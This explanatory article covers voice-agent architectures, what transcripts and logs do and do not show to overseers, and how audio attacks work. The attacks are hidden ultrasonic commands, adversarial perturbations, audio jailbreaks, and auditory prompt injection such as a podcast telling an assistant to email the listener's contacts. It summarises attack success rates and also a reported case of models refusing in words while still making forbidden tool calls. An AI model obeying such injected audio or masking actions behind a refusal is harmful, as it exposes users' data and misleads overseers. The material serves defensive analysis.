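# Oversight and interpretability for speech and audio models in voice agents

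## How a voice agent turns sound into action

A voice agent is an AI system that takes spoken input, usually answers in speech, and can call tools or take actions for the person speaking. Phone assistants are voice agents, as are the automated lines that take restaurant orders or answer delivery questions. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). By August 2026, ChatGPT's desktop app also let people control their computers by voice (Uberti and Malkani, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, 2026).

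Unlike a text chatbot's logs, a voice agent's logs may not show exactly what the language model received. In some designs the model works from a transcript of the speech. In others, a separate program writes the transcript and the model never receives it. Anyone checking the agent's conduct by reading its logs needs to know which design it uses.

### From air pressure to a spoken reply

Suppose a customer phones a shop and asks where an order is. The customer's voice makes the air pressure rise and fall, a microphone converts these changes into a voltage, and a circuit measures the voltage at fixed intervals. Each measurement is called a sample. Whisper, a speech recognition (speech-to-text) model that OpenAI released in 2022, uses 16,000 samples a second, which is enough to represent frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. It processes audio in 30-second stretches of 480,000 samples each.

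A single sample means almost nothing, so Whisper first computes a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. It measures the energy in a window of 25 milliseconds (400 samples), moves the window along by 10 milliseconds (160 samples) and repeats, so 30 seconds of sound (480,000 samples) gives 3,000 frames. Within each frame, Whisper groups the energy into 80 bands (128 in later large versions), which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as human hearing separates pitches. With 80 bands, the grid holds 240,000 numbers. It leaves out phase, the exact alignment of the sound waves, and blurs fine differences in frequency, so waveforms that differ in detail can give almost the same spectrogram.

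Next, the audio encoder, a neural network, turns the sound into the internal vectors that the rest of the model uses. Whisper's encoder begins with two layers of small filters that slide along the time axis. The second layer moves two frames at a time, which halves the 3,000 frames to 1,500 positions of 20 milliseconds each. A stack of transformer layers then lets every position draw on all the others, so the vector for one syllable also reflects the words around it. Whisper-small, one of the lighter versions, has 12 of these layers and a vector of 768 numbers at each position, so its encoder outputs 1,500 × 768 = 1,152,000 numbers for 30 seconds of audio. A person speaking at 150 words a minute says about 75 words in that time. The encoder cannot add information that the samples lacked, and many of its numbers overlap in what they represent, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much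 room there is for information that no transcript records. Whisper pads shorter recordings with silence, so a short question takes up just as many positions.

Whisper also has a decoder, a second network that writes out text from the encoder's vectors. Its developers trained the pair on 680,000 hours of speech in many languages, according to *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026), a study of what audio encoders represent. The other model in that study, HuBERT, has only an encoder, and it starts from the raw samples without a spectrogram. HuBERT's training needs no transcripts. The procedure hides stretches of a recording and trains the network to predict the label that an earlier round of the model assigned to each one. The larger versions of HuBERT learned from 60,000 hours of English speech. Like Whisper's encoder, HuBERT produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds. Audio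 researchers often study both models because anyone can download and inspect them, and because developers reuse encoders like Whisper's as the front end of larger systems.

These vectors can reach a language model in two ways. The simpler way is to run the decoder and give the language model the resulting text. In an audio-language model, a small connecting network instead converts the encoder's vectors into the format the language model uses for words, without producing a transcript. The converted audio then sits in the same sequence as the developer's written instructions.

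To find the customer's order, the language model produces a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text containing the name of a function (here, an order lookup) and the values to put into it (here, an order number). Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result. The tool call is text however the request came in, and nothing in it marks a digit misheard in a noisy street as less certain than a correct one. A speech synthesis model then reads the language model's text reply to the caller, or the voice model generates the audio itself.

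### The cascade

The cascade, the oldest of the three current designs, uses separate models for speech recognition, language and speech synthesis. The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade. OpenAI now describes its replies as slow and stilted, and acknowledges that information could be lost between the models.

The cascade has a large advantage for oversight. The language model receives only the transcript from the speaker, so a reviewer can read what the model acted on. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, still recommends this design where every stage has to be visible. An application can store the transcript, run policy checks before the language model responds, and synthesise speech only after the answer is approved, so an unacceptable sentence can be blocked before anyone hears it.

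The transcript accurately records the model's input, but not necessarily the call, because speech recognition makes mistakes. Whisper, for example, sometimes detects speech in audio that contains none, which Aparin and colleagues class as hallucination. Any resulting words would appear in the log as though the caller had spoken them, so an overseer who has to establish what the caller said also needs the recording.

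### The turn-based audio-language model

Advanced Voice Mode, which reached ChatGPT users in 2024, used a single model to listen and speak. GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI released to developers in May 2026, also uses a single model, which takes in speech, reasons, calls tools and answers aloud (OpenAI, *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, 2026). Skipping the transcription step saves time and keeps details of the voice that a transcript would lose.

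These models still work in turns. A small separate model, the turn detector, estimates when the speaker has finished, and the large model starts only after that. Uberti and Malkani, who worked on OpenAI's voice systems, explain that the agent cuts the speaker off if this estimate comes too soon and is sluggish if it comes too late. A pause for thought or background noise can trigger a wrong estimate.

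A transcript usually exists in this design too, but it is easily mistaken for a record of what the voice model understood. In the Realtime API, which developers use to access GPT-Realtime-2, a second model writes the transcript from the same audio. OpenAI's reference documentation warns that this text may diverge from the voice model's interpretation and "should be treated as a rough guide". If an application attaches a transcript to a user's audio, OpenAI specifies that the text stays with the message for reference and does not go to the model. Transcription runs alongside the reply, so the text may arrive after the agent has begun to answer.

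If a caller asks to move fifteen dollars, the transcription model may write "fifteen" while the voice model interprets it as "fifty". The log then shows a request for fifteen dollars followed by a transfer of fifty, with nothing to explain the difference. The transcript can also be wrong when the action is correct, and a reviewer could then blame the agent for a mistake it never made. In this design, the tool calls and their results are firmer evidence than the transcript because they record what the software did. To find out why it did so, a reviewer has to go back to the audio, though the audio contains only what reached the model.

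### The full-duplex model that delegates

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI replaced Advanced Voice Mode with GPT-Live as ChatGPT's standard voice system. GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time, and its audio no longer passes through a turn detector. Many times a second, the model selects whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool.

The other new feature is delegation, in which the voice model hands harder work to another model or tool while the conversation continues. At launch the second model was GPT-5.5. Developers got access on September 10, and they can choose the second model, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or one from another company, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). GPT-Live-1.1, which handles spoken letters and digits better, reached paying ChatGPT users on October 15 and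 developers on November 19, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times) in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026).

Sound travels between the caller and the voice model on its own fast connection, while delegated reasoning and tool calls run separately and return their results when they finish. A slow database can therefore delay its own result without making the voice stutter. When a session starts, OpenAI's server also opens a session with the backend model and loads the initial context into it, so the model is ready for the first delegated request.

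If GPT-Live runs the shop's phone line and the customer asks about the order, the voice model delegates the lookup and keeps talking. If the customer interrupts to correct the order number, the model can respond at once, but the first lookup keeps running because interrupting the conversation does not cancel work in the backend. The shop's application has to discard the outdated result. It also has to check permissions and get any required confirmation before changing an order. When the correct result comes back, GPT-Live puts it into its own words. The spoken answer is therefore separate from the completed action, and OpenAI advises developers to verify that the two match.

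The transcript's role is more complicated here than in older designs because it is a by-product for the voice model, which works on sound, but can be the main input for the backend. In OpenAI's client delegation mode, the developer runs the backend, and the signal that starts a delegated task does not include the task itself. The application has to work out what the user wants from the transcript and its own records, and OpenAI cautions that transcripts may contain mistakes. The voice model may therefore have taken an order number correctly while the backend model works from a wrong one. An overseer can learn a good deal from the transcript about why the backend acted as it did, but much less about why the voice model spoke as it did. In the alternative mode, OpenAI runs the backend and GPT-Live supplies the conversation context. This is less work for the developer, who then cannot review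 results before they reach the voice model.

Even the order of the conversation is partly reconstructed. People and agents now talk over each other, but ChatGPT's display and parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still rely on a sequence of separate messages. A server infers whose turn it is from partial transcripts and timing, and it may revise the newest message's wording, timing and speaker as more speech arrives. If the agent murmurs "okay", that may never become a separate message. Leaving it out is reasonable for a chat window, but matters more if the agent said it just as the customer asked whether a refund had gone through.

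Developers can nevertheless inspect a lot. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* describes a second connection to a running call that delivers the transcripts of both sides, the delegation events, and copies of the audio in both directions. The incoming audio shows what the system received but does not prove that the model used it, and the outgoing audio does not show when the caller heard it. Full recording is off by default, and OpenAI keeps recordings for 30 days, according to its *Managing GPT-Live sessions*. On long calls, when the conversation has filled more than 90% of the model's working memory, the service starts a replacement with the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history (tokens are the short chunks in which models process text), some of it summarized. After that, a reviewer with the whole transcript may see things that the model no longer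 has.

### What other developers offer

Google's current models for live conversation are Gemini 3.8 Live and a variant with extended thinking. Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026) announced both on September 15 in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*. Fortin and Schaeff's (2026) developer release, *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe*, adds a transcription model, the first component of a cascade. Amazon entered the field in April 2025 with Nova Sonic, a single model that takes in speech and answers in speech.

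Models with downloadable weights supported full-duplex conversation before GPT-Live. The French laboratory Kyutai released Moshi in 2024, and Nvidia built PersonaPlex on it in January 2026, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (2026) in the newsletter The Batch. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni has a "thinker" that generates text and a "talker" that generates speech, trained as one system, so its reply exists as text even when the request was only audio. Thinking Machines Lab also used delegation before GPT-Live, pairing a model for live interaction with a second one that reasons in the background.

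Vendors also produce transcripts in different ways. According to documentation from Pydantic, whose software connects applications to many companies' models, OpenAI's Realtime models and xAI's voice models use a dedicated transcription model, while Gemini transcribes natively. Native transcription spares the developer a second model, but the transcript is still an output of the system, and producing it natively does not show that the voice model acted on that text.

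### What comes in through a microphone

Anyone within range of the microphone can provide input to a voice agent. Sound waves add together in the air, so a single microphone records the customer, a colleague at the next desk and a television as one mixed stream of samples, with no labels for the sources. Someone can also type into an unlocked computer, but they have to get to the keyboard first. Developers treat the mixing as an everyday problem of conversation. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-Live-1, for example, include its reactions to background speech and to remarks meant for another person. Doing well on these tests means that the agent is less likely to interrupt at the wrong moment, but it doesn't show whether the agent would carry out a request from the wrong person.

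Sound also carries paralinguistic information, meaning what a voice conveys beyond words, such as emotion, accent, age and emphasis. "I'm fine" can be a reassurance or a plea, but the transcript is the same. A cascade loses most of this information in its first step, transcription, and Uberti and Malkani name tone and pacing among the cues that such systems ignored. Newer designs keep it, and an agent that can detect distress in a caller's voice may well give a better answer. But this sensitivity also allows the agent to make uninvited guesses about the speaker, and it makes the agent's behavior harder to review. If an agent treats two callers differently after they say the same words, the reason may lie in their voices, which a transcript doesn't capture.

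### Oversight and interpretability

Oversight means testing an AI system before release, checking it during use, and reviewing its use afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes all three. OpenAI tested the models on spoken requests before launch, runs automatic checks on inputs and outputs during calls, and applies the same review and enforcement afterwards as for its text models. Delegation complicates testing before release because, according to the card, delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it. OpenAI tested GPT-Live together with the backends that ChatGPT used in July, so a developer who connects a different backend has to test the new combination.

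Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally, in order to explain or predict its behaviour. In audio models, researchers mostly study the encoder's vectors. They might train a simple classifier, called a probe, to test whether the vectors contain information about the speaker's accent, or use a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the vectors as combinations of a few learned features. Oversight can work without interpretability, by comparing the model's inputs with its outputs. Interpretability could help most where that comparison fails, such as when the transcript and the action disagree and nobody can tell how the model interpreted the sound. But it requires access to the vectors, and OpenAI's documented controls for GPT-Live sessions provide only audio, text and events. Outside researchers therefore work mainly on models they can download, such as Whisper and HuBERT.

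## Hidden commands, perturbations, jailbreaks and injected instructions told apart

Research on how sound misleads voice agents uses four terms: hidden command, adversarial perturbation, audio jailbreak and auditory prompt injection. Papers use them inconsistently, partly because a perturbation is a method, a jailbreak is an outcome, and an injection is a relation between parties. A single recording can therefore fit several of the definitions.

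### The four definitions

A hidden command is an instruction that a device acts on but that people nearby do not hear or do not understand. It may be sent as ultrasound, which people cannot hear, or as speech so distorted that they may take it for noise. Some definitions cover only the distorted kind. The survey *Short-Range Audio Channels Security* (2020) describes hidden commands as "incomprehensible but still audible to humans", and *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts ultrasonic commands in a separate category. The wider definition seems more useful for oversight, because a bystander cannot raise the alarm in either case. Commands can also travel through solid structures or by light, according to *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of voice agents that run at least partly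 on home devices, cars and wearables.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a sound, computed to alter how a model interprets it. A listener still hears the original song or sentence, perhaps with a little added noise. A perturbation therefore needs a recording to start from. Hidden commands usually do not, according to *SoK* (2021), a review of attacks on voice processing systems. *An Overview of Vulnerabilities of Voice Controlled Systems* (2018) argues that hidden commands are not, strictly speaking, adversarial examples, because they do not resemble legitimate speech. Li and colleagues, by contrast, treat the hidden command as a more advanced adversarial attack. They include work by Schönherr and colleagues, who hid commands in audio whose original words listeners could still understand. This attack uses a perturbation to hide a command, so both labels are worth keeping.

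An audio jailbreak is spoken or other audio input that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training should refuse. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses an evaluator, E(x, o), which returns 1 if the model's response o to input x is unsafe under a stated policy and 0 if it is not. The same recording can therefore be a jailbreak under one model or policy but not another. For a voice agent, the response has to include actions as well as speech, because a reviewer who only listens to the reply can mistake a jailbreak for a refusal. Wang and colleagues cite a study, *Mind the GAP*, with cases in which a model refused a harmful request in words but still made the forbidden tool call.

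Auditory prompt injection is an instruction that a third party places in audio the agent processes for its user. The instruction may be innocent in itself, such as an order to cancel a subscription, but it is an injection because the person giving it has no authority to do so. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls the general case indirect prompt injection and notes that the user is often the one harmed. NIST also recognises direct prompt injection, in which users themselves try to override the application designer's instructions.

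### Three questions that separate them

| | Does it come from the user or someone else? | Could a person in the room hear and understand it? | What fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | Usually someone else | No | Recognition (the device finds words where people notice none), then the judgement of whose instructions count |
| Adversarial perturbation | Anyone able to alter the audio | The original sound, but usually not the change | Recognition or refusal, depending on the aim |
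| Audio jailbreak | Usually the user | Often | Refusal of a harmful request |
| Auditory prompt injection | Someone else | Sometimes | The judgement of whose instructions count |

The last column is the hardest to fill in for a real incident, but two questions help. The first is whether the agent would have behaved properly if it had received a perfect written transcript of what was said. If so, recognition failed. If not, the second question is whether the same request would have been acceptable from the person with the most authority over the account or device. A householder may ask the agent to unlock the front door, so an agent that does this for a stranger has made a mistake about whose instructions count. A request for help with poisoning someone is unacceptable whoever makes it, so an agent that answers it has failed to refuse.

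*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division, listing robustness, safety and authentication among six aspects of trustworthiness. The match is only approximate, because authentication establishes who is speaking but not which commands that person may give.

Wang and colleagues write the problem of authority as a formula. Let x be the sound and c the context of the conversation. The agent first estimates who spoke, ŝ, and whom they were addressing, d̂. A policy P then decides whether to permit the requested operation u, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If s and d are the true speaker and addressee, a security failure occurs when

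P(ŝ, d̂, u, c) = 1 while P(s, d, u, c) = 0.

In words, the agent permits something it would have refused had it known who was speaking and to whom. The formula covers only this narrow kind of failure, and it has no term for intent. The operation u is the same on both sides, so an agent that mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" does not count as failing. An audio jailbreak by the rightful user does not count either, because the agent has identified the speaker correctly.

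### Overlaps, and disagreements over the words

Someone could alter a podcast with a perturbation that carries an instruction no listener notices. Suppose a user asks an agent for a summary, and the agent follows the instruction and produces material that its safety training should have blocked. The attack is then a hidden command, an adversarial perturbation, a jailbreak and an injected instruction. If the perturbation had only garbled the summary, it would be an adversarial perturbation but none of the other three.

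Not everyone would call the podcast a jailbreak. NIST defines a jailbreak as a kind of direct prompting attack, which is an attack by the system's primary user, and here the user did nothing wrong. But the same NIST document describes an attacker who could "inject" a jailbreak to override an application's instructions. According to SC Media, OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, has classed jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. Willison (2024), a software developer, complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

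Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a review of prompt injection, seem to offer the best way to tell jailbreaks from injections. They define a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attack on the model's own safety training, and an injection by how it works, as text that overrides the instructions of an application or user. The two overlap, but neither contains the other. Making a shop's support agent recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the shop's rules. If a model has no other instructions, tricking it into producing forbidden content is only a jailbreak, because there is nothing to override. Their definition of injection is wider than the one for auditory prompt injection above, because it includes attacks by the application's own users. They classify a spoken instruction by its words, treat audio as a means of delivery, and leave out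 perturbations that carry no readable instruction.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) uses "audio injection" for four scenarios, ranging from interfering audio to attempts to hijack the model's judgement. Wang and colleagues classify the paper under confusion about the authority of instructions, while Feng and colleagues discuss it among jailbreaks. A figure for "injection" is therefore hard to interpret or compare with others without knowing who supplied the audio and what the experimenters counted as success.

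### Five hard cases

In a hypothetical case, an actor in a television advert asks a smart speaker to order washing powder, and the speaker in a viewer's living room places the order. *Short-Range Audio Channels Security* describes an early attack that used the same mechanism, in which malicious software played a recorded command to a phone's assistant through the phone's own speaker. The advert contained no hidden command, since everyone in the room heard and understood it, and it was not a jailbreak, since the order was harmless and there was no safety refusal to overcome. The agent misjudged whose instructions to follow. Whether this was auditory prompt injection depends on the advertiser's intent. If the script was meant to trigger viewers' devices, it was, because an always-listening agent processes the sounds of the room for its user. If the actor was only playing a scene, there was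 no attack, although the device failed in the same way. Intent also affects how much blame the advertiser bears, but it hardly changes the manufacturer's share, because the product accepted a purchase order from a television broadcast either way.

The podcast can be a hard case even without any perturbation. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an episode in which a voice audibly says that any AI assistant should email the listener's contacts. If the agent sends the emails, this is a plain case of auditory prompt injection, even though people can hear the instruction. The user may never listen to the episode, which is presumably why they asked for a summary. Damianakis and Psounis, summarising several developers' documents, place uploaded files among the sources that carry no authority, so the agent should report the instruction and not follow it. It should do the same when a host innocently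 tells listeners to subscribe to a newsletter. A user can, however, give the podcast some authority by asking the agent to sign up for whatever the host recommends. The correct behaviour then changes although the words of the episode do not, which is why context appears in the formula. An episode played aloud near the microphone is harder for the agent to handle than an uploaded one, because the host's voice arrives through the same channel as the user's.

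If a model refuses a harmful request in one accent and answers it in another, the answered request is an audio jailbreak by outcome, and Feng and colleagues include accent among the ways delivery can change a model's behaviour. But NIST requires a jailbreak to be "intended to circumvent restrictions", and the speaker may simply talk that way and have intended no trick. Someone else might get the same answer deliberately, by generating the sentence in many synthetic voices and keeping whichever one works. The two recordings could be identical, so establishing intent requires other evidence, such as a series of near-identical attempts. Each speaker is responsible for asking, and the developer is responsible for safety training that depends on accent. Before blaming the training, a tester has to rule out two other explanations. The model may have misheard the second version and answered a milder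 question, which would be a recognition error, or its answers may vary from one run to the next even in the same voice.

Misheard harmless sentences fit none of the four terms. Li and colleagues mention that Siri, Apple's assistant, has started up when people nearby said "Are you serious?" Everyone could hear the words and nobody meant to trigger the assistant. The system made an ordinary recognition error. Such errors matter for oversight because they can leave a log that looks just like one from an attack or misuse. If speech recognition turns an innocent remark into a threat, a reviewer without the recording will look for a culprit when there isn't one.

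A caller phones a bank's voice agent, gives another customer's name and asks for the balance. The agent recognizes every word correctly, and giving out balances is part of its job. The caller is the user of the conversation but a stranger to the account, so the question about the source of the input has two answers. Wang and colleagues treat imitation of a customer's voice as identity spoofing, and distinguish who is speaking from what that person may control. Giving a false name in one's own voice is ordinary fraud of a kind that also works on human staff. The intent is clear, and the caller deserves most of the blame, though a bank that accepts a name as proof of identity deserves some. If the caller instead claims to be a doctor to get instructions that the model should refuse to everyone, the lie is a way to jailbreak the model.

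### Why the distinction matters for defence

A check aimed at one failure can be irrelevant to another. Filtering out ultrasound doesn't block an instruction spoken aloud in a podcast. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't stop it from ordering washing powder when a voice on television tells it to, because that request isn't dangerous. Speaker verification may block the television's command, but a verified customer can still attempt a jailbreak. Li and colleagues similarly found that, in older voice assistants, some defences worked against several kinds of attack, while others stopped one kind but not another.

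In a cascade, a guard model (a separate model that can block inputs or outputs) can check the exact words a hidden command produced. But with an audio-language model, a guard that reads only the transcript may miss the command.

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a guard based on a related distinction, between how a recording sounds and what is said in it. One part checks the sound for things like a child's voice, a celebrity's voice or a scream. Another transcribes the speech and checks the words against a policy, and a final step combines the two results according to the application. Kang and colleagues argue that a voice-cloning service may mainly need to detect the voices of restricted people, whereas in voice chat most of the risk comes from the words. They point out that a transcript often cannot reveal a harmful sound or a speaker's age. Their benchmark does not show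 how often that matters in practice, because they kept only unsafe recordings that ordinary transcript checks had failed to flag.

Asking for confirmation before an agent acts handles more of these cases, because the check happens at the tool call, however the order arrived. It could catch the washing powder order, the emails to the listener's contacts and the misheard amount, provided the confirmation reaches the real user and the television cannot answer it. It won't stop the caller posing as a bank customer, who will simply confirm. A jailbreak whose harm lies in the spoken answer may involve no tool call to confirm.

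## Sounds that people and machines hear differently

Hidden commands and adversarial perturbations both use sounds in which a device detects words that people nearby don't notice. Researchers have produced such sounds in laboratories since 2016, but the evidence that the sounds endanger products people use is uneven.

### Why the gap exists

Human hearing stops at about 20,000 hertz, and lower than that in most older people, but the microphones in many phones and smart speakers respond to higher frequencies. Speech recognition has no use for these frequencies, and Whisper's sampling rate cannot represent them, but an ultrasonic signal can still reach the model as speech because the microphone alters it before sampling. A real microphone's voltage does not follow the air pressure exactly, and this slight distortion can reproduce the pattern of the ultrasonic signal at the frequencies of ordinary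 speech. The copy forms inside the microphone, so people in the room do not hear it, and filters that remove ultrasound after this point leave it in place.

A learned recogniser opens a different gap. It picks up from its training recordings which patterns go with which words, and nothing in that training makes it ignore everything a listener would ignore. Even a short recording has so many samples that a change can be tiny at every one of them and still move the result a long way. Let x be the original recording, δ the change and f the model. A perturbation aimed at a chosen output t satisfies

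D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε and f(x + δ) = t, although f(x) ≠ t.

D measures how different the two recordings sound, and ε is the level below which a listener should not notice the difference. Researchers usually calculate D from the signal, for example from how loud the change is compared with the original. This only approximates human hearing, so a low value does not prove that nobody would notice.

### The record since 2016

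In 2016, researchers in the United States hid voice commands in noise, and phones obeyed them, as the news site Silicon Republic recounted in 2018. When the researchers had no inside knowledge of the recogniser, listeners still understood 41% of the distorted commands, compared with 81% of normal ones. Most people clearly understood a distorted order to call the emergency services. When the researchers had full knowledge of an open recogniser, they disguised the commands much better, and only one of 377 attempted transcriptions captured the meaning.

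Lepori and Firestone (2020) thought transcription was too demanding a test. In *Can you hear me now?*, they made new commands by the second, harder method and ran five experiments with 100 people each. Listeners who could not write the words down could still tell a command from the same clip played backwards, supply the missing last word of a familiar phrase, and answer simple sums. Someone who catches only "9-1-1" may well guess what the phone is about to do. So "unintelligible" in the 2016 results means only that people could not transcribe the command, not that they would notice nothing.

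Attackers can avoid audible noise altogether by sending commands as ultrasound. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, sent such commands to 16 devices running seven speech recognition systems and succeeded on nearly all of them. Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, separately succeeded in sending commands to an Android phone and an Amazon Echo from two to three metres away.

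The best-known perturbation result came a year later, when Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, tried to make DeepSpeech, an open recogniser, transcribe each of 100 recordings as ten different wrong phrases. All 1,000 attempts worked. On average the change was 31 decibels quieter than the original recording, so its peaks were about a thirty-fifth as high. Another team hid commands in songs, and none of more than 200 listeners identified them.

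Two studies applied these methods to current models. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings so that 13 open audio-language models followed an attacker's aim instead of the user's request. Their method, AudioHijack, had average success rates of 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour, on user requests the attacker had not seen. It also worked on agents that Microsoft and Mistral host commercially. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) used sound at the very top of the hearing range to deliver jailbreaks to open and commercial models.

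The two studies offer very different evidence about what people notice. Ling and colleagues asked 32 adults whether a clip contained the hidden signal, and accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 52.5% across five background settings, about what guessing would give. The youngest participant was 21, though, and teenagers generally hear higher frequencies. Chen and colleagues tested no listeners. They based the word "imperceptible" on signal measurements that compared each altered recording with a copy that already had a similar echo, so the score leaves out whatever a listener might notice about the echo itself. The user hears the podcast or song perfectly well, and the claim is that nobody notices the alteration, although news reports called these sounds inaudible.

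### Does the sound survive a real room?

These results imply a threat to deployed products only if several other conditions hold, the first being that the sound still works after crossing a room. Ultrasonic commands work over short distances. Zhang and colleagues reached devices from between 2 and 175 centimetres with a powerful laboratory transmitter. With a phone as the source, the range was 2 centimetres, and a small amplifier raised it to 27. An Apple Watch recognised a command to turn on airplane mode every time in office noise, 80% of the time in café noise, and 30% in street noise. Later work extended the range to 25 feet (about 7.6 metres), according to Silicon Republic.

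Ling and colleagues used ordinary loudspeakers and got better results. With background noise playing, speech recognition misheard only about 2 to 4 words in 100, and the jailbreaks' success rate hardly changed between one metre and four. This is good evidence that the premise holds in a quiet home or office, but their noise tests stopped at 60 decibels, and the street noise in the 2017 tests was 75 to 85.

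Perturbations have a much worse record when played aloud, because they depend on fine detail that the loudspeaker and the room blur. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) points out that a sound that works as a file may fail when played aloud, and that some earlier attacks worked only with the loudspeaker used to make them. Carlini and Wagner reported that their examples stopped working when played through the air. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022) still listed the problem as open. Chen and colleagues did not settle it, since they sent their recordings to the commercial agents as files and tested no phones or smart speakers.

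But many agents now accept files. When a user uploads a podcast for a summary, or an agent fetches audio from a web page by itself, the audio reaches the agent without passing through a loudspeaker and a room. An online meeting is a partial case, because an attacker can feed altered sound straight into the call. Attacks on these uses do not need the first premise, so the main weakness of the older perturbation attacks no longer protects users.

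### Does the attacker need the model?

Ultrasonic attacks exploit the microphone, so they require little knowledge of the software that processes its signal. Zhang and colleagues found that success depended heavily on the device's audio hardware and varied between device models from the same manufacturer running the same assistant. An attacker would therefore have to study the victim's model of device, but could buy one to do so.

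Ling and colleagues also had no access to the internals of the models they targeted. Their headline figures need careful reading because they reflect both getting the words across to the model and getting it to answer. Grok-4 answered 78% of their harmful requests, but only 18% when the researchers removed one part of the jailbreak wording and delivered the audio the same way. How readily models answer harmful spoken requests in general depends more on safety training than on hearing.

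Access matters far more for perturbations. *SoK*, the review of attacks on voice processing systems, found that most papers had not checked whether a perturbation computed on one model would work on another, and the papers that had checked mostly reported failure. AudioHijack requires access to a model's architecture and parameters. In *The Quiet Place*, an article for the magazine Futurism, Christian called this the catch, but added that companies build many commercial systems on open models.

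The three commercial agents in the study fit that description. Two were hosted models related to ones that Chen and colleagues could run on their own machines, and attacks on them succeeded 52% to 98% of the time, depending on the attack's aim. The third, Mistral's Voxtral-Small, shares an audio encoder with the local model but has a different language model, and the success rate fell to between 14% and 65%. The researchers sent only recordings that had already worked locally, so these figures are transfer rates, and an attacker's overall success rate would be somewhat lower.

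The Voxtral-Small result is perhaps the most useful for a developer, because it suggests that reusing a public encoder brings some of the risk with it, even when the rest of the system is different. It gives no direct evidence about models with private encoders, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transfer between model families remains poor. Attackers can try to work without inside access, but Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hearing Without Noticing?* that fooling robust commercial recognisers takes large changes, which often leave the audio noisy, garbled or with an audible command in it. Their own work aims to reduce this problem, so the obstacle may not last.

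### Do the product's own checks stop it?

A wake word is a phrase, such as "Hey Siri", that makes an assistant start listening. Wake words aren't secret, and Zhang and colleagues used ultrasound to activate every system they tested that required one. An agent already in a call doesn't need a wake word.

Voice matching, which checks whether the speaker sounds like the owner, is a more serious obstacle. When reporters asked about hidden commands in 2018, Google cited its Voice Match feature and Amazon cited an optional PIN for purchases. Silicon Republic noted that Voice Match covered only a limited number of situations. Synthetic or recorded speech may also pass for the owner's voice. A PIN avoids this weakness because the attacker has to know the number, but it protects only the actions that require it.

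AudioHijack gets past the wake word and voice matching because the rightful user opens the session, then unknowingly asks about a recording that contains an attack. The user passes every check. A check on the action, such as a permission limit or a request for confirmation, could still stop the harm. The study tested simple agents that were not part of any finished product.

Microsoft objected on these grounds in a statement that Christian reproduces. The company described the tests as "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself" and said that it offers developers tools for adding further protection. The objection is partly fair, because an agent that can only summarise audio cannot email anyone's contacts, whatever its model produces. But the statement gives no figures on how many developers add protection or how well it works against altered audio. The third premise is therefore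 plausible for a badly protected agent, but it remains untested for a well protected one.

### Would anyone bother?

Attackers had little to gain from hijacking early voice assistants. Doug Szajda, a computer scientist whose work the University of Richmond has described, imagines elevator music that makes a phone dial a premium-rate number. Attackers can gain more from agents that use tools. Chen and colleagues got the hosted agents to run sensitive searches, download files from a source the attacker controlled, and email user information. The attack also takes little computing time. The lead author said that a signal takes about half an hour to prepare and then works on the target model whatever the user asks.

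One argument against expecting attacks through altered podcasts is that criminals have easier methods. According to the University of Texas at San Antonio, a researcher who showed that near-ultrasound could control popular voice products said that hackers' most popular way into devices is social engineering, meaning tricking people. A phishing email works on anyone who believes it, while an altered podcast works only if the listener gives the file to an agent that runs a vulnerable model and has access to something worth stealing. An attacker would probably gain more by targeting one company whose agent processes every voicemail than by targeting podcast listeners at large.

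Someone who wants a forbidden answer can ask their own device, so they gain little from secretly delivering a jailbreak to a stranger's phone and having it read the answer aloud. Ling and colleagues argue that the same channel could carry commands, which would be more useful to a thief, but they measured only jailbreaks.

None of these studies documents a hidden-audio attack on an unwitting person outside an experiment, and Szajda describes attempts on commercial voice systems as still mainly proof of concept. This is some evidence that the risk has been low so far, but it is weaker than it looks because a victim of an inaudible command would have heard nothing to report, and the log might show the command as though the user had spoken it.

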